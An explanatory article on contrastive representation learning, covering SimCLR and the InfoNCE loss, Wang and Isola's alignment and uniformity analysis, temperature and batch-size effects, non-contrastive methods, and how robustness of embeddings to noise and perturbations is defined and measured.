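# Alignment, uniformity and the robustness of contrastive representations to small input perturbations

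## What is contrastive learning, and what does robustness to small perturbations mean here?

Contrastive learning is a method for training a neural network on unlabeled data. The network, called an encoder, turns an input, such as a photograph, into a vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding. Training moves the embeddings of inputs treated as similar closer together and those of other inputs farther apart. Other programs can then use the embeddings instead of raw pixels, for instance to sort photographs into classes or to find pictures that resemble a given one.

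The latent space, where embeddings lie, is reputed to be robust, so a photograph with a little noise should have an embedding close to that of the clean photograph. Researchers usually attribute this to alignment, which is how close the embeddings of similar inputs are, and uniformity, which is how evenly embeddings cover the space available to them. But both "robust" and "a little noise" can mean several things here.

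### Two crops of one photograph

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, a widely used form of contrastive learning for images. From a training photograph of a dog, for example, SimCLR makes two randomly altered copies. For each copy, it cuts out a rectangle, resizes it to a standard size and shifts the colours, and sometimes it also mirrors or blurs the result. Each random alteration is called an augmentation. One copy might show the dog's head in a bluish tint, and the other its hind legs and some grass in grey. The two copies form a positive pair, which training treats as similar although their pixels hardly match.

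Every other photograph in the batch (the group of images the network processes together) gets the same treatment. A batch of 4,096 photographs yields 8,192 crops, so each dog crop has one positive partner. The other 8,190 crops are its negatives, and training pushes its embedding away from theirs. SimCLR uses no labels, so crops of a second dog in the batch also count as negatives, and these are called false negatives.

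Each crop passes through two networks. The backbone, typically a 50-layer image network called ResNet-50, produces a vector *h* of 2,048 numbers. The projection head, a much smaller network, turns *h* into a vector *z* of 128 numbers. Training minimizes a contrastive loss computed from *z* alone. The standard choice is the InfoNCE loss, which is low when the *z* of one dog crop is more similar to the *z* of the other than to those of the negatives. After training, SimCLR's users discard the projection head and work with *h*. "Embedding" can therefore refer to either vector, and a finding about *z* may not hold for *h*.

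### Why embeddings have length 1

SimCLR measures how alike two vectors are by their cosine similarity, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at a right angle and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Scaling the vectors to length 1 and then taking their dot product gives the same number. The vectors of length 1 form a circle in two dimensions, the surface of a ball in three and the unit hypersphere in *m* dimensions. For SimCLR's *z*, *m* is 128.

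The loss turns similarities into probabilities. Wang and Isola (2020) point out in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* that, without scaling to a fixed length, an encoder can make those probabilities arbitrarily extreme by lengthening all its vectors. The loss could then fall without any change in which inputs lie near which. Fixed lengths also make training more stable. On a sphere, if a class's embeddings gather in one compact cap, a flat plane can always separate them from the rest, which is not true of a cluster in the middle of ordinary space. Wang and Isola add that nobody has yet rigorously explained why the hypersphere works so well.

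On the unit hypersphere, distance and cosine similarity carry the same information. For two vectors *u* and *v* of length 1,

‖*u* − *v*‖² = ‖*u*‖² + ‖*v*‖² − 2 *u*·*v* = 2 − 2 cos(*u*, *v*).

A cosine of 0.995 thus means a distance of 0.1. Even a cosine of 0.9 means a distance of about 0.45, roughly a third of the 1.41 between two embeddings at a right angle. The greatest possible distance is 2. These conversions don't apply to a raw *h*, which has no fixed length, so two such vectors can point in the same direction and still lie far apart. Anyone who reports how far noise moves an embedding therefore has to specify which vector they measured and whether they normalised it.

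### How researchers judge a frozen encoder

An encoder does not predict classes by itself. To test how useful its embeddings are, researchers freeze its weights and add a simple classifier, most commonly a linear one. The linear classifier learns one set of weights per class from labelled examples. It then uses each set to compute a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers and predicts the class with the highest sum. Its decision boundaries are flat, so it does well only if the encoder has already separated the classes.

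Nearest-neighbour evaluation needs no further training. It stores the embeddings of labelled examples, finds the *k* closest to a new embedding and takes a majority vote of their labels. Wang and Isola used both methods, with *k* = 5, on a collection of small photographs.

Noise can affect a linear classifier and nearest-neighbour search differently. A linear classifier can give almost no weight to directions in the latent space that do not help distinguish the classes, in which case movement along those directions hardly affects its prediction. Nearest-neighbour search weights every direction equally, so the same movement can change the set of neighbours considerably.

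Some studies instead fine-tune the whole network, meaning they continue training it on labelled data. This changes the encoder, so any robustness may come from the labels as much as from the contrastive training.

### What has to stay the same

Take a photograph and a slightly noisy copy of it. Someone who calls the encoder robust may be making any of three claims:

- **The embedding moves little.** The displacement, meaning the distance between the noisy copy's embedding and the clean one's, is small.
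- **The neighbours stay the same.** The stored images closest to the clean photograph are also the ones closest to the noisy copy.
- **The predicted class stays the same.** A classifier on top of the encoder gives both versions the same answer.

If an embedding does not move, its nearest neighbours and predicted class stay the same, but even a small displacement can change either. When an embedding moves by a distance *d*, its distance to any stored embedding changes by at most *d*. Its nearest neighbour is therefore certain to stay nearest only if the second-nearest was more than 2*d* further away. In a crowded region the gap may be far smaller, and a displacement of 0.05 can reorder the whole list of neighbours. The predicted class is certain to stay the same if the displacement is smaller than the margin, which is the distance from the embedding to the nearest point where the prediction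 changes. A tiny displacement can therefore change the predicted class of an embedding close to that boundary, while an embedding deep inside its class can move a long way and keep the same prediction.

*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) gives an example of a stable prediction from an unstable representation. The experiment described photographs by a sparse list of active concepts and added two types of noise to that description. The top predicted class was the same under both, so a test of accuracy alone would not have distinguished them. But noise of equal strength in all directions moved the description 90.27 units from the original, compared with 5.15 for noise that followed the shape of the data, and retrieval under it returned fewer neighbours of the right kind.

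Small displacement alone also doesn't make an encoder useful. An encoder that maps every input to the same point has zero displacement under any noise, but it can't distinguish a dog from a lorry. This failure is called collapse. Displacement is therefore meaningful only relative to the distances between the representations of different inputs.

Papers differ in which claims they test. *Multi-Way Representation Alignment* (2026) reports "drift", defined as 1 minus the cosine similarity (half the squared distance, for vectors of length 1), separately from how often a search still finds the right match. It adds noise to the embeddings, not the inputs. In *Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Learning Robust Textual Representations*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2021) define a robust representation of a text as one that both gives the same prediction after a small change and keeps its similarity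 to the original above a threshold.

### What happens to the input

The simplest change is random noise, which adds an independent random number to each pixel value. These numbers usually come from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, whose standard deviation σ sets the strength of the noise. The noise does not depend on the picture or the model.

Common corruptions are the unplanned degradations that cameras, weather and file formats produce. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard test set, ImageNet-C, which uses 15 types of corruption, including motion blur, fog, frost and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. Gaussian noise is also one of the 15, so the line between noise and corruption is partly a convention. The distinction is still useful because heavy fog changes a picture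 a great deal and in a structured way, so we can infer little about its effects from an argument about small random changes.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker computes, usually with full knowledge of the model, to do the most harm to its output. A common limit on the change to each pixel value is 8/255 of its full range. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, the largest such change has a length of about 1.74, roughly the same as random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255. The attacker's advantage therefore comes from choosing a direction that affects the model's output.

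Hendrycks and Dietterich define a separate measure for each type of robustness. In the table, *g* is the classifier, *x* is a clean image and *y* is its correct class.

| Measure | What has to hold | For which changes |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption robustness | *g*(corrupted *x*) = *y* | average over common corruptions |
| Perturbation robustness | *g*(perturbed *x*) = *g*(*x*) | average over small everyday changes |
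| Adversarial robustness | *g*(*x* + δ) = *y* | worst change δ within a small size limit |

A good score under random noise does not imply a good score under attack, because a model can do very well on average and still fail completely in the worst case. The measures also differ in what they compare. Corruption robustness compares the model's answer with the correct one, so it mixes stability with accuracy. Perturbation robustness compares the answer only with the model's own answer for the clean image, so a classifier that gives every image the same label would score perfectly. None of the three measures evaluates the embedding. The German specification DIN SPEC 92001-2, which *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) cites, also distinguishes corruption robustness from adversarial robustness.

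A shift of the whole data distribution is different from a small perturbation of a single input. For example, an encoder trained on daytime photographs might be given photographs taken at night. The night photographs have no clean daytime versions to compare them with, so researchers cannot measure a displacement, only whether accuracy holds up. *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* (2022) includes tests ranging from altered pixels to changes in an entire dataset.

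Robustness to wrong labels or mismatched training pairs is also a different kind of robustness, because the errors are in the training data rather than in the trained encoder's input. *Your contrastive learning problem is secretly a distribution alignment problem* (2025) describes special loss functions for handling such errors.

### The claim, and who makes it

The claim is that contrastive training makes the encoder insensitive to small differences between versions of the same input and keeps different inputs apart, so the encoder will map a slightly noisy input close to its clean version and far from other inputs.

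Wang and Isola state this claim most cautiously, writing that alignment makes features "(mostly) invariant to unneeded noise factors". "Noise" here means whatever differs between the two members of a positive pair, such as crop position or tint. *On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning* (2025) also describes alignment as invariance to the random factors that augmentations introduce. Neither statement covers changes that were not among the augmentations, and SimCLR's usual set does not include added pixel noise.

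Other authors go further. Chen, Xie and colleagues apply the idea to text and present alignment and uniformity as a way to get representations that withstand both random and adversarial changes of wording. *Self-Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Sampling for Self-supervised Point Cloud Learning* (2021) credits contrastive learning with robustness to random jitter in point clouds, the sets of 3D coordinates that describe an object's shape. *CoLVR* (2026), which trains a model to reason about images in its latent space, attributes robustness to the spread of representations. It argues that a compressed latent space is more sensitive to noise than a contrastive one, though its test adds noise to the model's internal state rather than to the image. Pang, Liu and Zhou (2022) make the strongest claim in their paper *RUSH*. They argue that contrastive training has a "natural robustness" that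 extends to adversarial attacks, because it implicitly limits how fast the output can change with the input.

Some papers also make the claim in passing. *Automatically Identify and Rectify* (2025), which is about clustering noisy data when each item comes in several views, calls contrastive learning a proven way to make representations more robust. The survey *Self-supervised Learning* (2020) lists adversarial examples, wrong labels and common corruptions in one sentence, as if robustness to one went with robustness to the others.

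A more modest approach is to train directly for robustness to a particular kind of noise. *DAWN* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains the controller of a four-legged robot with the clean and noisy depth images of one scene as a positive pair, and with other scenes as negatives. Because the noise is itself the augmentation, the training objective directly rewards similar representations for the clean and noisy images. Under the general claim, this similarity would result from training on crops and colour changes alone.

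Some researchers hold the opposite view. Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, argue that uniformity makes contrastive encoders more sensitive to perturbations than supervised encoders, which learn from labels. *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025) says that self-supervised learning, which includes contrastive learning and uses no labels, is much more sensitive to corruptions than supervised learning. *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* finds that contrastive encoders are usually more robust than supervised ones when the corruption comes after pre-training. These papers compare the accuracy of the two ways of training, which doesn't establish how close a contrastive encoder places a noisy photograph to its clean version.

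## Why does the contrastive loss favour alignment and uniformity?

SimCLR trains on the InfoNCE loss alone and never computes alignment or uniformity. In an idealised setting with unlimited negatives and an encoder that can compute any function, this loss is lowest when embeddings are perfectly aligned and spread perfectly uniformly. Real training departs from that setting in several ways, which determine the kind of latent space it produces.

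### The loss, term by term

Let *f* be the whole encoder, including the projection head and the scaling to length 1. Take a crop *x*, its positive partner *y* and *M* negatives *x*₁, …, *x*ₘ. Write *s*⁺ = *f*(*x*)·*f*(*y*) for the cosine similarity of the positive pair and *s*ᵢ = *f*(*x*)·*f*(*x*ᵢ) for the similarity between *x* and the *i*-th negative. The InfoNCE loss for *x* is

loss = −log [ exp(*s*⁺/τ) / ( exp(*s*⁺/τ) + Σᵢ exp(*s*ᵢ/τ) ) ].

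The exponential turns each similarity into a positive number and exaggerates the differences between them, more strongly when the temperature τ is smaller. The fraction can be read as the probability that the encoder picks out the correct partner from among the negatives. Its negative logarithm falls towards 0 as that probability approaches 1, and training minimises the average of this logarithmic term over many crops.

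Suppose the positive similarity is 0.8, two negatives have similarities of 0.5 and 0, and τ is 0.5. The three exponentials are 4.95, 2.72 and 1, so the correct partner gets a probability of 57% and the loss is 0.56. Raising the positive similarity to 1 lowers the loss to 0.41. Reducing the closer negative's similarity to 0 instead lowers the loss to 0.34.

The logarithm of a fraction is a difference, so the loss splits into two parts:

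loss = −*s*⁺/τ + log [ exp(*s*⁺/τ) + Σᵢ exp(*s*ᵢ/τ) ].

The term −*s*⁺/τ pulls positives together. The log-sum term pushes negatives apart, because it shrinks when their similarities fall. *s*⁺ also appears inside the logarithm, where raising it increases the loss, but the first term always outweighs this effect, so a higher positive similarity always lowers the loss. Once an encoder gives both crops the same embedding, *s*⁺ is at its maximum of 1, and the encoder can lower the loss further only by moving the embeddings of different photographs apart.

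### The limit of many negatives

Wang and Isola made this precise in their Theorem 1. The log-sum part grows by roughly log *M* as negatives are added, so they subtract log *M* and let *M* go to infinity with τ fixed. The loss then converges to

−(1/τ) E[ *f*(*x*)·*f*(*y*) ] + E*ₓ*[ log E*ₓ₋*[ exp(*f*(*x*)·*f*(*x*⁻)/τ) ] ],

where E stands for an average: over positive pairs in the attraction term, and over independently drawn inputs *x* and *x*⁻ in the repulsion term. The theorem has three parts:

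- The attraction term reaches its minimum exactly when the encoder is perfectly aligned, meaning that both members of every positive pair get the same embedding.
- If any encoder can spread the data's embeddings perfectly evenly over the hypersphere, then such encoders, and no others, minimise the repulsion term.
- With *M* negatives, the loss deviates from the limit by an amount of order *M*^(−1/2).

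The convergence comes from the law of large numbers. After division by *M*, the sum over negatives is a sample average, whose error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*M*. The positive pair's own contribution to the log-sum shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/*M*. Quadrupling the number of negatives therefore roughly halves the bound on the deviation. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) uses an error term of *e*/√*M* for a loss without a temperature. This is about 0.01 at 65,536 negatives, the number used in MoCo, a contrastive method that draws its negatives from a long queue of stored embeddings.

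The guarantee is much weaker at low temperatures. Wang and Isola's bound contains the term exp(2/τ)/*M*. With *M* = 65,536 negatives, this term is below 0.001 for τ = 0.5 but about 39 million for τ = 0.07, a value common in MoCo-based training. The bound is a worst case, so the true deviation can be far smaller, but the proof does not show that practical numbers of negatives are enough at such temperatures.

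Training follows the gradient of the loss, so it also matters whether the gradient converges. *The Geometric Mechanics of Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) proves that it does for any fixed encoder weights and temperature. Wang and Isola also treat the opposite extreme of a single negative, where a perfectly aligned and perfectly uniform encoder, if one exists, still minimises the loss.

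An older explanation of InfoNCE relies on mutual information, a measure of how much can be learned about one variable from another. Van den Oord and colleagues, who introduced the loss, showed that minimising it maximises a lower bound on mutual information, as *Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss* (2026) recounts. Wang and Isola preferred to analyse the loss directly because tighter bounds on mutual information often lead to worse representations in practice.

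### Why an even spread minimises the repulsion term

For vectors of length 1, exp(*u*·*v*/τ) equals a constant times exp(−‖*u* − *v*‖²/(2τ)). The second exponential is a Gaussian potential, which is 1 when two embeddings coincide and falls quickly as they move apart. It is like the energy of two particles that repel each other at short range.

The uniform distribution is the only one that minimises the average potential over all pairs. Wang and Isola take this from the mathematics of energy on spheres, and the core of the argument is short. Call the uniform distribution σ, and write any other distribution as σ + ν, where ν records where the other distribution has more mass than σ and where it has less. The surpluses and deficits in ν cancel, so its total is zero. The average potential of σ + ν then has three parts:

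energy(σ + ν) = energy(σ) + 2 × interaction(σ, ν) + energy(ν).

The interaction between σ and ν is zero. By symmetry, evenly spread particles produce the same potential at every point of the sphere, so the contributions from the surpluses and deficits in ν cancel. The Gaussian potential is strictly positive definite, which means that the energy of ν on its own is positive unless ν is zero everywhere. Any departure from σ therefore raises the total energy.

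The repulsion term has a logarithm between its two averages, so the proof needs one more step. Wang and Isola show that, at any minimum, the average potential is the same at almost every occupied point. The logarithm can therefore move outside the outer average without changing the term's value, which leaves the Gaussian potential to minimise.

If the loss added up the similarities of negatives without the exponential, any distribution whose mean is the zero vector would minimise it, even one with half the photographs at one point and half at the opposite point. The exponential rules this out because crowding at one point raises the loss by more than distance elsewhere can lower it.

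### What the theorem does not guarantee

Perfect uniformity is not always possible. Wang and Isola show that perfectly uniform encoders exist if the inputs have at least *m* − 1 dimensions, where *m* is the number of entries in an embedding, and if the data have a bounded probability density, so that no single input has a nonzero probability. SimCLR's embeddings have 128 entries, so the first condition requires at least 127 dimensions. A colour photograph has far more pixel values than that, but photographs fill only a thin part of the space of all possible pixel values. If that part has fewer than 127 dimensions, perfect uniformity may be impossible.

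Alignment and uniformity conflict on a finite dataset. Perfect alignment maps every crop of a photograph to the same point, so the embeddings of 50,000 training photographs occupy at most 50,000 points on the hypersphere and leave the rest empty. No encoder can therefore be both perfectly aligned and perfectly uniform on such data.

The theorem also does not determine which photographs become neighbours. Wang and Liu (2020) point out in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* that swapping the embeddings of two photographs, together with those of their augmentations, leaves the loss unchanged. A perfectly aligned and uniform latent space could therefore place a photograph of a dog beside one of a lorry and far from those of every other dog.

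Real encoders usually do group dogs together. In *InfoNCE Loss Provably Learns Cluster-Preserving Representations*, Parulekar, Collins and colleagues (2023) attribute this to limits on what the encoder can compute. They study a simplified encoder whose outputs are all +1 or −1, so embeddings lie on the corners of a hypercube. Their main assumption is that no output can divide a class without also separating some image from one of its own augmentations. If some such encoder can keep every class whole and spread the classes evenly over distinct corners, then minimising InfoNCE finds an encoder that does so, with any finite number of negatives. They also prove that if there is no limit on what the encoder can compute, minimising the loss gives no meaningful guarantee for later classification. Whether the latent space is arranged usefully therefore depends on the network and the augmentations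 as well as the loss.

### Temperature

An encoder that is both perfectly aligned and perfectly uniform minimises the limiting loss at every temperature τ. No real encoder can be both, so temperature determines the trade-off between alignment and uniformity that training reaches.

Wang and Liu worked out how from the gradients. The pull on the positive pair is as strong as the pushes on all negatives combined. Each negative's share of the push is

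exp(*s*ᵢ/τ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ₖ/τ),

with the sum running over negatives only. For two negatives with similarities of 0.5 and 0, the closer one receives 62% of the push at τ = 1 and more than 99% at τ = 0.1. As τ approaches 0, only the nearest negative counts, and an encoder trained on that limit learned nothing useful. As τ grows without bound, all negatives receive the same push, and the loss turns into the plain sum of similarities that an uneven distribution can also minimise.

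The table gives Wang and Liu's results for ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Accuracy is for a linear classifier on the frozen encoder. The uniformity loss is the logarithm of the average Gaussian potential, so a lower value means the representations are spread more evenly. The last column gives the average cosine similarity between representations of photographs in the same class.

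| Temperature | Accuracy | Uniformity loss | Similarity within a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 71.53% | −3.917 | 0.093 |
| 0.3 | 75.10% | −3.693 | 0.380 |
| 0.7 | 69.03% | −3.323 | 0.427 |
| 1.0 | 63.57% | −3.08 | 0.456 |
| Plain sum (τ → ∞) | 48.09% | −1.742 | 0.528 |

The encoder with the most evenly spread representations in the table is not the most accurate. The negatives nearest to a crop are often false negatives, meaning images of the same class, such as another dog of the same breed. At a low temperature, the loss concentrates most of its repulsion on these negatives, which breaks up the class. A high temperature keeps classes together but confines all the representations to a smaller region. On the four datasets that Wang and Liu tested, accuracy peaked at a temperature of 0.2 or 0.3.

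Temperature also affects alignment. Positive similarities came closer to 1 as τ rose, so encoders trained at low temperatures spread their representations more evenly but aligned positive pairs less well. Wang and Liu attribute this to the hardest negatives, which resemble the crop's own partner, so pushing them away works against pulling the partner closer.

They also tested whether concentrating on close negatives helps without the exponential. When they kept the plain sum but used only the 4,095 nearest embeddings as negatives, accuracy on ImageNet-100 rose from 48.09% to 74.31%, close to the best InfoNCE result, and the uniformity loss fell to −3.917. In practice, applying the repulsion to close neighbours seems to matter most, and the exponential is one way of doing that.

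### Small batches

When the batch is small, SimCLR's loss compares each photograph with only a few others (its negatives) in each step.

*On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning* compares this with training on all *n* photographs at once. If the embeddings have at least *n* − 1 dimensions, the best full-batch encoder gives every positive pair a similarity of 1 and every negative pair a similarity of −1/(*n* − 1). For four photographs, the embeddings form the corners of a regular tetrahedron, and each negative pair has a similarity of −1/3.

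Now divide the four photographs into two fixed batches of two. Within each batch, the loss is lowest when the two embeddings are at opposite points of the sphere, and nothing controls how one batch lies relative to the other. If the two batches lie along lines at right angles, two of the six pairs have a similarity of −1 and four have a similarity of 0. If they lie along the same line, photographs from different batches share a point, although the loss is at its minimum. The average similarity is −1/3 in every case, but the variance rises from 0 for the tetrahedron to 2/9 for the right angle and 8/9 for the shared line. In general, with batches of *m* photographs, the variance of negative similarities lies between

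(*n* − *m*) / ((*m* − 1)(*n* − 1)²) and *n* times that value.

Both bounds fall as the batch grows and reach zero when the batch contains the whole dataset.

Fixed batches exaggerate the problem, because ordinary training reshuffles the photographs. Cho and colleagues had earlier shown that minimising InfoNCE over all possible batches gives the same optimum as minimising it over the full batch. But the effect also appears in ordinary training. *On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning* trained SimCLR encoders with randomly drawn batches on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The variance of negative similarities was higher with batches of 32 (0.1649) than with batches of 512 (0.1396).

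A sixteenfold increase in batch size thus removed only about 15% of the variance. Perfectly uniform embeddings in *m* dimensions have a variance of 1/*m*, so 0.14 is far from uniform unless the latent space has only a few dimensions. Some of the remaining variance is useful, because photographs of the same class should be more alike than photographs of different classes. In the same paper, an extra penalty that pulls every negative similarity towards −1/(*n* − 1) cut the variance to about 0.09–0.10 and improved accuracy, most of all with small batches. According to the paper, however, the penalty can also suppress variance that reflects real structure in the data.

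Some contrastive losses can push negative pairs too far apart, even with a full batch. For any encoder with unit-length embeddings, the average positive similarity can exceed the average negative similarity by at most 1 + 1/(*n* − 1). If training pushes the average negative similarity below −1/(*n* − 1), perfect alignment becomes impossible. This can happen at some settings of the sigmoid loss, a contrastive loss that scores each pair separately, but not at the full-batch optimum of InfoNCE.

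### Methods without negatives

Several widely used methods train on positive pairs alone. Like SimCLR, they pull augmentations of the same input together, but they need another way to prevent collapse, because an encoder that maps every input to the same point is perfectly aligned.

BYOL, which Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Bootstrap your own latent*, uses two copies of the network. The online copy receives one augmentation and has a small additional network, the predictor, which is trained to predict the target copy's output for the other augmentation. Gradients update only the online copy. The target's weights are a moving average of the online weights and keep at least 99.6% of their old value at each step. A constant output, known as collapse, would bring BYOL's loss to zero, but the target is not updated to lower the loss, so training need not end there. Grill and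 colleagues saw no collapse in their experiments and conjectured that collapsed states are unstable. A similar method without the predictor did collapse.

Later theory partly supports them. Ponce, Terver and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, prove that this kind of training does not, in general, minimise any smooth function, and that if it converges, the result is generally not collapsed. They also prove that, for linear networks, training the same objective with gradients flowing through both copies always leads to collapse. In their own experiments on video, however, the weights did not appear to converge, so the guarantee against collapse may not apply there. *The Impact of Semantic Pairs on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2025) still describes BYOL's avoidance of collapse as not fully understood.

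DINO also trains a student network to match a teacher whose weights are a moving average of the student's. *ViTAMINS* (2026) lists centering and sharpening among its techniques. Centering subtracts a running average from the teacher's output, which prevents collapse to one dominant entry for every image but encourages collapse to equal entries. Sharpening applies a low temperature to make the output peaked, which has the opposite effects.

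Barlow Twins has an explicit term against redundancy. Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, compute the correlation *C*ᵢⱼ, across a batch, between entry *i* of one augmentation's embedding and entry *j* of the other's. They minimise

Σᵢ (1 − *C*ᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ *C*ᵢⱼ²,

where λ is a positive weight. The part with *C*ᵢᵢ makes each entry agree across the two augmentations, like the attraction in InfoNCE. The part with *C*ᵢⱼ makes different entries carry different information. In a shortened training run on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the full loss gave a linear classifier 71.4% accuracy. Without the redundancy part accuracy fell to 57.3%, and without the agreement part to 0.1%, which is chance. Barlow Twins worked almost as well with batches of 256 as with larger ones, whereas SimCLR lost about four percentage points at that size. Unlike SimCLR's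 *z*, its embeddings do not have length 1.

Collapse can also be partial: the embeddings of different photographs may differ but lie within only a few dimensions of the latent space. *A theoretical framework for self-supervised contrastive learning for continuous dependent data* (2025) reports that SimCLR avoids complete collapse but not partial collapse, and *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) notes that partial collapse also occurs in methods built to decorrelate the entries.

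## How are alignment, uniformity and the effect of noise measured?

Wang and Isola proposed two losses, one to measure alignment and one to measure uniformity. Lower values are better, and researchers use the losses both to train encoders and to evaluate trained ones. Neither loss involves a noisy input, so measuring robustness requires a separate test, which compares how far noise moves an embedding with how far apart the embeddings of unrelated inputs are.

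### The two losses

The alignment loss is the average, over positive pairs *x* and *y*, of the distance between their embeddings raised to a power α:

alignment loss = E[ ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)‖^α ].

The usual choice is α = 2. For embeddings of length 1, a loss of 0.5 then means an average cosine similarity of 0.75. The loss is 0 if both members of every pair have the same embedding and 4 if their embeddings are always at opposite points. If embeddings covered the hypersphere evenly, pairs of unrelated inputs would have an average loss of 2.

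The uniformity loss uses two inputs *x* and *x*′ drawn independently of each other:

uniformity loss = log E[ exp(−*t* ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)‖²) ].

The exponential is the Gaussian potential from the analysis of InfoNCE, and *t* sets how quickly it falls with distance. At *t* = 2, the potential is 1 for two embeddings that coincide, 0.37 at a distance of 0.71 and 0.018 at a distance of 1.41, so close pairs dominate the average. The potential in Wang and Isola's Theorem 1 has *t* = 1/(2τ), so *t* = 2 corresponds to a temperature τ of 0.25.

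Each loss is one line of code in *align uniform*, the library that Wang and Isola (2020) published. The alignment function takes two tables with one embedding per row, in which matching rows form positive pairs. It subtracts one table from the other, raises the length of each row of the difference to the power α and averages the results. The uniformity function takes a single table. It squares the distance between every two different rows, multiplies each square by −*t* and exponentiates it, then takes the logarithm of the average. Neither function scales the embeddings to length 1, so the user has to do that first. Otherwise, multiplying every embedding by ten would lower the uniformity loss without spreading the embeddings more evenly.

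### What the values mean

If four embeddings are spaced evenly around the unit circle, each has two neighbours at a squared distance of 2 and one opposite point at a squared distance of 4. At *t* = 2, the potentials are 0.0183, 0.0183 and 0.0003. Their average is 0.0123, and its logarithm is −4.40. The published code returns this value because it compares only different rows. The definition, however, draws *x* and *x*′ independently, so they can be the same input. If each embedding is also paired with itself, at distance 0 and potential 1, the average rises to 0.259 and the loss becomes −1.35.

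The table gives the uniformity loss at *t* = 2 for several arrangements. Self-pairs do not affect the loss for the even spreads, because they are a vanishing share of the pairs among infinitely many points.

| Arrangement | Self-pairs counted | Self-pairs left out |
|---|---|---|
| All embeddings at one point | 0 | 0 |
| Two opposite points | −0.69 | −8 |
| Four points at right angles on a circle | −1.35 | −4.40 |
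| Even spread over a circle (2 dimensions) | −1.58 | −1.58 |
| Even spread in 3 dimensions | −2.08 | −2.08 |
| Even spread in 10 dimensions | −3.25 | −3.25 |
| Even spread in 128 dimensions | −3.94 | −3.94 |

The values for even spreads come from Wang and Isola's formula for the lowest possible loss in *m* dimensions, −2*t* + log ₀F₁(; *m*/2; *t*²). Here ₀F₁ is the sum of *z*ⁿ / (*a*(*a*+1)…(*a*+*n*−1) *n*!) over *n* = 0, 1, 2 and so on, with *a* = *m*/2 and *z* = *t*². As *m* grows, the sum approaches 1 and the lowest loss approaches −2*t*, which is −4 at *t* = 2. In many dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles, so their squared distance is close to 2 and their potential is close to exp(−4).

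A uniformity loss is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of dimensions. A value of −1.58 is perfect on a circle but very poor in 128 dimensions. In high dimensions, good and mediocre encoders also score within a narrow range just above −4, so a difference of 0.1 can be substantial.

The measured uniformity also depends on the batch size. Among *B* embeddings, a fraction 1/*B* of all pairs are self-pairs. For evenly spread embeddings in 128 dimensions, the true value is −3.94, but counting self-pairs gives about −2.99 for a batch of 32, −3.76 for 256 and −3.93 for 4,096. Leaving them out removes most of this error, but the loss can then fall below the theoretical minimum. For example, 32 equidistant embeddings, as far apart as possible, give −4.13. Two papers' values are comparable only if they use the same *t*, the same number of dimensions and the same treatment of self-pairs,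 and preferably the same batch size.

Measurements also vary by chance between training runs. *Shape* (2026), which trains an encoder for 3D models of industrial parts, reports uniformity losses of −3.80 and −3.82 for two training variants. It treats a gap this small as within the variation expected between single runs and does not rank the variants.

### Do lower losses go with better encoders?

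Wang and Isola trained 523 encoders. They trained 306 on STL-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 64 on NYU-Depth-V2, a set of indoor scenes where the task is to predict the distance to each surface. Another 45 were trained on ImageNet-100 using versions of MoCo. The other 108 were text encoders trained on sentences from books, with neighbouring sentences as positive pairs. The training losses were weighted combinations of InfoNCE, the alignment loss and the uniformity loss, though some encoders used only one or two of these. Temperature, batch size, number of dimensions and length of training also varied.

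In all four groups, the encoders that did best on the later task tended to have low values of both losses. Wang and Isola also compared the best encoder trained on InfoNCE alone with the best one trained on the alignment and uniformity losses alone. The table shows the results and a separate comparison on the full ImageNet. The depth results are mean squared errors, so lower is better.

| Task | InfoNCE alone | Alignment and uniformity losses alone |
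|---|---|---|
| STL-10, accuracy | 80.46% | 81.15% |
| Depth, error | 0.7024 | 0.7014 |
| ImageNet-100, accuracy | 72.80% | 74.60% |
| ImageNet, accuracy | 67.5% | 67.69% |
| Film reviews, accuracy | 77.51% | 73.76% |
| Product reviews, accuracy | 83.86% | 80.95% |

Only the ImageNet-100 gain is more than a percentage point. The difference on the full ImageNet is 0.19 points, and five runs of the InfoNCE version had a standard deviation of 0.1. The small advantage in depth prediction reverses if the predictor uses features from one layer earlier (0.7592 against 0.7575).

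On text, the two losses did three to four points worse than InfoNCE, which does not fit Wang and Isola's description of the direct losses as "comparable or better" overall. Unlike their image training, their text training used separate encoders for the two sentences of a pair, did not draw batches at random, and scaled embeddings to length 1 only for evaluation. Any of these differences could be responsible. Low values of both losses still went with higher accuracy across the text encoders, so the metrics worked better for diagnosing those encoders than for training them.

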